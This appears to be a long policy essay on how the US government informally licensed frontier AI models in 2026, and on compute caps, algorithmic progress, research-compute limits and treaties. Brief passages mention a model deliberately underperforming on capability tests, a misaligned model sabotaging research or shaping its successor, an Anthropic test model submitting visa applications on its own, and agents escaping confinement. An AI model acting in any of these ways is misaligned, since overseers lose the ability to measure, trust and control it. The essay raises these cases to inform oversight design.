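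Executive Order 14409 requires several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they and officials choose together. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), denies that this authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the 30-day limit covers only the period before release to partners, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

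Developers could lawfully refuse all of this, and the order set no penalty for refusing. TechTarget doubted that the review would be as voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. Most leading developers had little reason to refuse, because they had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. CSIS therefore expected the order to change little. The order had almost none of the features of a licence. Officials could not reject a model that a developer submitted, and the classified test selected models for review but set no standard for them to pass.

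### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much harder line. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

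Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique uncover only minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would force all developers to stop releasing models. It had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone check. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns first.

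Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the letter, since wilful breaches of export law carry up to 20 years in prison. It could have applied for a licence or sued, but it negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, which had lasted 18 days. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

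A licence requirement therefore existed for two models from one company, Anthropic. Officials could refuse permission or attach conditions, and they had in effect withdrawn a product already on sale. But they had announced no general rule or standard, so Anthropic's competitors could not tell what would get their own models switched off.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time officials had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and from 26 June customers needed government clearance to use the model (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*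 (2026), the company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Sam Altman then spent about two weeks in talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after getting what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

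OpenAI had received no order and could lawfully have launched on 26 June, but it might have waited to avoid a more damaging shutdown after launch. Suppose a company loses one unit for each day it delays a launch and three for each day of a shutdown after launch, because customers have begun to rely on the model. A 13-day wait like OpenAI's would lose it 13 units, and an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's would lose it 54. Waiting then has the lower expected loss if the chance of a shutdown is above 24%, and a company that feared a longer shutdown would wait at even lower odds.

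The order's review is hard to call voluntary after Kessler's testimony to the House committee in July. He said developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

### The unpublished framework

The order had given officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review, and they finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. The White House then declined to publish the final framework. The framework is not classified, but an official told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web.

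Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the models. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have only limited access. Limiting employees' access is unusual, since many proposals ignore internal use. However, officials asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, which is too late to control most internal use.

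Open-weight models are exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found some people worried that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, and others worried that it could hurt those companies if customers come to prefer government-approved models. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although Chinese companies would have been very unlikely to give them to the NSA anyway.

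A developer can still lawfully stay out of the framework, but the consequences are harder to estimate than they were in June, because a company that has not seen the text cannot be sure whether its model is covered. Conner also asks whether developers may still share unreleased models with foreign governments. This matters for safety because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

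### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here is only Trump's new name for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day, so the accord covers today's models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

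1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance likewise said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

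The administration nevertheless set up a body to follow up on the accord. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the group and that Vance and Bessent would be members. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force starts work* that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. But an Anthropic test model had recently submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". One of those leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report such incidents.

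On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

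A company could lawfully abandon the accord at any time, but doing so would annoy an administration that has already switched off one company's models. The company might also be sued if it went on advertising promises it no longer kept, because American law forbids deceiving consumers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic should find the promises easy to keep, since both already work with outside assessors. The accord is the least like a licence of all the steps, but it applies to training and internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

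The table compares each step with the six parts of a licence.

| Part of a licence | Order of 2 June | Letter to Anthropic | GPT-5.6 | August framework | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prohibition | No | Two models only | No | No | No |
| Application | Optional | Yes | Informal talks | Optional | No |
| Published standard | No | No | No | No | In outline |
| Power to refuse | No | Yes | By implied threat | Unclear | No |
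| Conditions | No | Yes | Approved customers first | Limits on staff access | Audits and oversight, by promise |
| Power to withdraw | No | Yes | By implied threat | Unclear | No |

"De facto licensing" fairly describes June and July, when OpenAI postponed a planned launch and waited for approval. It is harder to say whether the term still applied in December. The administration's public position had moved towards self-policing, but outsiders cannot see whether companies still negotiate each release in private.

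### Did the government have the power to do this?

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also relied on a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

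Both were a stretch. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knew of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

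No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. An order that lasts 18 days will often end before a judge can decide anything. A company would struggle to challenge even a longer order, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. OpenAI had even less to challenge, since it had received only a request.

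The department faced few checks from inside the government either. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter did not need their formal approval. The department could therefore stop Anthropic's models with fewer approvals than it would need to permit an ordinary sensitive export.

### Secret criteria and political favours

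*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warns that a president could use such discretion against opponents. Officials could secretly approve the Republican Party as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor that the president's family had invested in go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic had a bad relationship with the administration. The Defense Department had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some observers suspected the June letter had more to do with that dispute than with Fable.

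OpenAI also had to restrict its model, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But the government made a request to OpenAI before launch, whereas it imposed a ban on Anthropic afterwards. The difference might reflect the models, the timing or the companies' political connections, and outsiders can't tell which because the government hasn't published its reasons. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. If officials did decide honestly, the secrecy should worry them, because outsiders can't distinguish their decision from a corrupt one.

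Critics on the right share much of this complaint. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

Informal control can also suit the companies under it. Just Security argued in June that a large developer that trusts its access to the White House may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a comprehensive law. Events since then only partly support this. Three leading developers commented on the draft framework while smaller ones were left out, but one of those three had just lost its best models for more than two weeks.

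### Speed, flexibility and classified knowledge

The administration's defence is that it could act quickly. Congress had passed no law for governing these models, and a Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) stressed that officials had needed only two weeks to find a way to protect security without giving up America's lead. OpenAI's 13-day wait was very short compared with drug approval. Informality also let officials loosen the controls in stages. It is sensible to give a hacking model first to the people who defend hospitals and power grids, so that they can repair flaws before criminals find them.

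Secrecy has some justification as well. The NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service is already using a flaw that a model has just found, and it could not explain this in public. If it published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them. But neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret. The government could publish who should submit a model, who decides, on what grounds and how to appeal, without revealing any test questions. American judges already examine classified evidence in closed sessions, so secret evidence does not rule out an appeal.

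A statute could add a time limit and a hearing without losing much speed, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for emergency orders. The MONITOR Act would give pre-release approval a legal basis. Anthropic complied with the June letter but asked for a government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler, by contrast, told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

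### China's filing system

China has had a formal approval system since August 2023, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* came into force. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator and censor, through its provincial office. In practice, companies wait for approval before they launch, although the Chinese word for filing normally suggests a simple notification. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

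This is much closer to a licence than anything the United States did in 2026, because it has a general prohibition, an application, a power to refuse and a published standard. Under the technical requirements issued in 2024, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

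These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The 2024 requirements mention AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but only as risks for companies to monitor, with no pass mark. A 90% pass mark would be useless for such dangers anyway, since it would allow 100 bad answers in 1,000. The rules also exempt models a company uses only internally, and they do not clearly cover weights it publishes for others to run. A Chinese developer could therefore satisfy the regulator without showing that its model cannot hack a power grid or that its agents cannot escape the systems they are confined to.

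The American review checks for dangerous hacking skills, but its criteria are secret. China publishes its criteria, which mostly concern speech. China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. It also gives some support to the Center for American Progress's fear that officials who control the release of AI models will want to control what the models say.

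## Compute thresholds, compute caps and limits on pace

Officials can test a model's hacking ability or grade its answers only once the model exists. Compute is easier to regulate in advance because a developer has to arrange for the chips before training starts, and anyone who knows the plans can calculate the total. This is why so many rules for frontier AI start with an amount of compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

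A compute threshold only triggers duties when a training run exceeds it, while a compute cap forbids any run above the limit. If legislators set a threshold wrongly, some companies do needless paperwork or some models go untested. A wrongly set cap is more serious because it may stop harmless research altogether or permit a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Calculating the size of a training run

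Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

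A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.67 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹², or 10²⁴ FLOP. If 1,000 chips each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $1.4 million.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the Chinese developer's reasoning model R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

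A compute threshold can miss the training it is meant to cover if the law defines an operation too narrowly. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, so a literal reading would leave out nearly all frontier training. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by counting any integer or floating-point operation, and it includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

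Companies often keep their training compute totals secret. Where they disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are good enough for a database but not for a prosecution, so a compute law must also require developers to keep records and hand them over.

### The numbers on one scale

Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, proposed banning all AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for armies as well as companies. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, developers would have to show that they had suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and protection against theft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a similar agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute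 (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Their agreement would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring.

The laws in force set much higher thresholds and don't ban models that exceed them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue of more than $500 million.

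The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably taken place since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts one 2026 model at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and includes a guess that it is Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| FLOP | What happens at this level | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's treaty starts to regulate | 42 minutes |
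| 10²² | Scher and colleagues require approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Both drafts ban training | 29 days |
| 4–5 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 4–5 months |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 10 months |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty bans training | 2 years |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 applies | 8 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 40 years |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Forum estimate for a 2026 model | 103 years |

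Both proposed bans start at 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They also expected better algorithms to make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP much more capable by the time any agreement came into force. They accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry and investors a lot of money, and end America's lead.

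The proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models. This would make it less disruptive, but it would also protect the leading companies' current products from new competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times more compute than any newcomer could lawfully use, though they would lose their future products, which presumably matter more to them.

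The thresholds in existing laws have a different problem, which is that more and more models cross them. Grok-3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that planned to inspect a handful of models would soon have far too many. Defining the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date would keep the number manageable. But the threshold would then rise as runs grew, and a model that was dangerous enough to inspect last year could fall below it without having become any safer.

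### Should an official project be exempt?

Miotti and Akash Wasil's policy paper *Taking control* (2023) adds an exception to the cap. A single body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could do research above 10²⁴ FLOP in highly secure facilities. MAGIC would also set the cap for everyone else.

A reasonable argument for the exception is that researchers may be unable to learn how to make powerful models safe without having any to study, and that governments might accept a cap more readily if they shared in what the consortium built. Miotti's treaty text leaves out the exception but has some of the same difficulty. Its international agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, but it is hard to see how the agency would get that evidence without building anything above the cap.

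The objection to exempting a consortium is that the case for a cap rests on nobody knowing how to build these systems safely. Scher and colleagues think this applies to everyone, "including regulators or an international standards body". Good security keeps thieves out, but it may not contain a system cleverer than the people guarding it. The exemption also makes the cap harder to defend politically. Governments may accept that something is too dangerous for anyone to build, but they are less likely to accept a cap that exempts a consortium in which they have little say.

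MAGIC would also have a conflict of interest, since every reduction in the cap would protect its own monopoly. Exempting single experiments a little above the cap would be easier to justify, if each had a stated safety purpose, a set stopping point and approval from a separate body. Researchers could then study systems above the cap without one organisation having permission to build AGI.

### How quickly better algorithms wear down a cap

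A cap limits compute, but people fear capability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

Suppose a government sets its cap at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model would need today. If that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the margin lasts log 10 / log g years. With g = 3, this is 2.1 years.

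The threefold figure is older and mainly describes pre-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gave a similar figure of 3.5. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examined how fast the lowest compute used to reach a given ability falls once some model has reached it, and one way of averaging the results gave 60. A high figure for catching up is unsurprising because followers can learn from the leaders, and anyone trying to stay under a cap would also be a follower.

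The last column of this table shows how long it would take before a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as good as Grok 4, whose training used 500 times as much compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | 500-fold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 1.6 years |

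Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is that developers who kept to the strictest proposed cap could match it by early 2028 if research continued as before.

The evidence for all these figures is poor. Developers seldom publish their compute, benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and the published estimates that Epoch AI collected have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Benchmark gains may also overstate how much more useful the models are. But a cap has to work even if the unfavourable estimates are right, and at 50-fold a year an annual treaty conference would be too infrequent.

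By the same figures, a cap at today's frontier would achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms add a tenfold gain, the combined effect is equivalent to using 50 times more compute each year. Freezing the size of training runs would leave the gain from algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale it would remove only about 40% of the yearly growth, or about 60% if algorithms improve threefold a year.

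### Does algorithmic progress itself need compute?

This calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that. It compared modern language models, which use the transformer design, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 6.3 times the efficiency of an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

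The study estimates by extrapolation that two changes account for 88% of the progress between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more in larger training runs. Much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from applying a few old ones with more and more compute. If so, a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports this. It reports a finding by researchers at the University of Chicago that the biggest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and check.

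I would not lean on this too heavily, and neither does Epoch AI.

The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolated the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Under a cap, developers would keep every gain they had already made at the permitted size. Epoch AI suspects that much recent progress came from better training data, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A cap on the size of runs would do little to stop developers from improving their data.

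### Ways round a limit on training

OpenAI's GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 even though it used less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI was short of time and did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which set a new state of the art. A cap set just below GPT-4.5's training compute might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

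A law can count the compute used in post-training, as SB 53 does, but a cap on training does not limit how long a finished model runs. Many recent models answer better when given longer to work on a problem. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The 10²⁴ FLOP that trained the 100-billion-parameter model above could produce about 5 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Barnett's partial answer is that making a model dangerous in this way might still take a large cluster, which the authorities would already be watching.

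Distillation, in which one model learns from another, is another way around a compute cap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute. A strict cap would prevent anyone from building stronger models to copy, but people could still copy today's models as long as those stay in service. Legislators could add the original model's compute to the copy's total, but this would be difficult to enforce because model-written text can be hard to tell apart from other text once it is in a training set.

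A developer could also spread a run over many sites. The 29-day run on 1,000 chips would take about 290 days on 100 chips, or 29 days on ten separate groups of 100 if they could work together efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods. Under a cap, a secret project might still benefit from a longer run, because its law-abiding competitors would be improving more slowly. Barnett suggests limiting the memory or size of clusters that escape monitoring, and asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run creates. A lower cap makes verification harder, because a cheat needs fewer hidden chips.

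### Lower caps, capability triggers and limits on research

Regulators could keep lowering the cap to offset better algorithms. Miotti's treaty would have its members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, members would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²¹ in three years. If they improved threefold a year, the same cut would take a little more than six. One chip can do 10²¹ operations in 29 days. Barnett accepts that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

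The compute cap would need to fall automatically unless members voted to hold it. If lowering it required a new agreement every year, one reluctant government could keep it unchanged while better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. With automatic reductions, the governments that wanted a higher cap would have to win a vote to keep it.

Capability triggers avoid having to guess how much compute is dangerous. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking models with a combined benchmark score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjusting the rules as the score rises. Some of the tests would be private so companies could not train for them. A company might also teach its model to do badly on purpose. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research for evidence of it.

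Capability thresholds can't be applied before training, because there is no model to test. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model exists and someone can steal it. Barnett adds that a government could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, as the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. Compute and capability thresholds therefore work better together. A compute threshold can identify the training runs that need testing at set points, and the results can determine whether a run may continue. This would be much weaker than a cap, but less likely to stop harmless work.

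MIRI's researchers want to limit research as well. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check, such as better methods for training across many sites. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limit to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might find it hard to hide their disappearance from public work.

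Restricting algorithmic research is the most troubling part of the plan. Compute limits are appealing partly because officials can count chips and leave ideas alone. Once better algorithms threaten to undermine the cap, officials have to decide which ideas people may work on, and a method for training a medical model with less compute may also help someone build a dangerous one. Military laboratories would probably not let foreign inspectors check their research. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will reveal much less. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so late restrictions cannot undo the gains already made.

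### Limiting research compute instead

A cap on the size of training runs leaves companies free to use their other chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project would limit how much compute goes into improving models, whatever the size of any single run.

The simplest version is a temporary pause. The government would order companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile data and find ways to run models more cheaply, so the group regards this only as a stopgap.

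For the longer term, it suggests reserving about 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so the rule would cut that share about tenfold for a similar company.

The publication requirement exists because safety research and ordinary research often overlap, and regulators would struggle to tell them apart. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. But the company would avoid using its best secret methods in safety experiments, which could make the findings less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and raise the share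 once the arrangement worked.

The 70% also needs protection, because a company could sell access to an outside firm that used the model to generate training data, then buy the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to stop buying AI-generated data and training on their customers' conversations. Auditors with employee-like access would check that outside use was genuine.

Companies with millions of customers would find this rule much easier to meet than a research laboratory with no product, which would have nobody to serve with 70% of its chips. The AI Futures Project sells no models, so it has no commercial stake in the rule. But a law like this would need to exempt small laboratories, or it would protect existing companies from competition.

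### How much would it slow them down?

The group modelled the effect of starting these limits when AI can fully automate coding. It assumed that what companies learned from the published safety research would be worth another 5% of compute, so the effective allowance for improving models would be nearer 10% than 5%.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the group's model for a similar case, a tenfold cut in all research and training compute. It estimates that getting from one level of capability to a higher one would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Progress slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers as the company finds better algorithms and gets more out of each remaining chip. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithms are improving now, which is badly measured and also determines how long a cap would last.

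At that rate, the 18 months in the group's risk-budget example would become nine years. But research compute stays at the lower level in the model, whereas a percentage rule would let it grow with the company's total. If OpenAI's compute grew threefold a year, as its compute spending has, 5% of the total would equal the old 50% after 2.1 years. A fixed percentage would therefore mostly delay research rather than slow it permanently. To keep research at the slower pace, the regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or also limit total compute.

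The AI Futures Project has a different objection to its own proposal, which is that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. It also warns that a long international slowdown would leave many chips that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, companies could use them all for AI research at once, and progress might be extremely fast. A cap on training runs would carry the same risk.

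### The nine-month rule

Another of the group's options would let companies use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models. If each model helps to build the next, this rule would allow at most four steps in three years, however fast the research becomes. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at least 12.

In the group's modelling, this policy allows faster progress than the 70% and 25% shares while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, which is closer to what the group wants. Customers would probably get each model before it started work on its successor, so the public would see new abilities sooner relative to the company's researchers. A misaligned model would also have to wait before it could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself. Like IFP's conditional rule,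 the policy would hardly slow anyone down if AI never sped up research much.

Enforcing it would take a lot of judgement. Auditors would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug is using it for AI research. Exceptions for safety work and monitoring would be useful, but companies could exploit them. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further problems. It is unclear when a continually updated model has finished training, and capabilities could build up without the feedback on alignment that comes from real use. The law could restart the clock after any substantial update, but companies and regulators would then argue about what "substantial" meant.

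### Could the US government impose such limits now?

The group believes that the US government could impose limits on compute and capability with almost no further preparation. One reader disagreed because no existing statute mentions shares of compute or limits on capability. The Defense Production Act lets a president direct industry to produce what the country needs in an emergency, and using it to make data centres do less would reverse that purpose. The reader thought a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. The group members' median forecasts for fully automated coding range from 2027 to 2030, so the rules could easily arrive too late.

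Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that officials had already held back models in 2026 without a licensing law. Both points are true, but asking a company to delay one launch is much simpler than supervising how it uses every chip for years. The SAFE AI Act draft would give both the limits and the auditors' access a firmer legal basis. A company can currently withdraw that access, and is most likely to do so when an audit is about to slow its research.

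## Treaties: what states would promise and why they might keep it

A limit on American AI companies alone would help only until China caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they expect a third country would reach the frontier within a couple of years. A treaty could close these gaps, though proposals differ widely in what states would promise.

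### Four kinds of promise

The mildest promise is to enforce common minimum standards. Each government makes its developers test their models, guard the weights and report accidents, without requiring them to slow down. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no comparable convention seems to exist for frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe one design, in which an international organisation would certify countries that enforce the standards. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

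Under a conditional treaty, development continues until a danger sign appears, then stops. A shared limit on pace slows development from the beginning. A halt forbids all work above some level until the members agree it is safe to continue.

The stricter the promise, the more a country can gain by breaking it. Ignoring a minimum standard saves a country's companies some money, but secretly breaking a halt might let the country build superintelligence while its rivals comply. Those rivals will therefore want far better proof that nobody is cheating on a halt.

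### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

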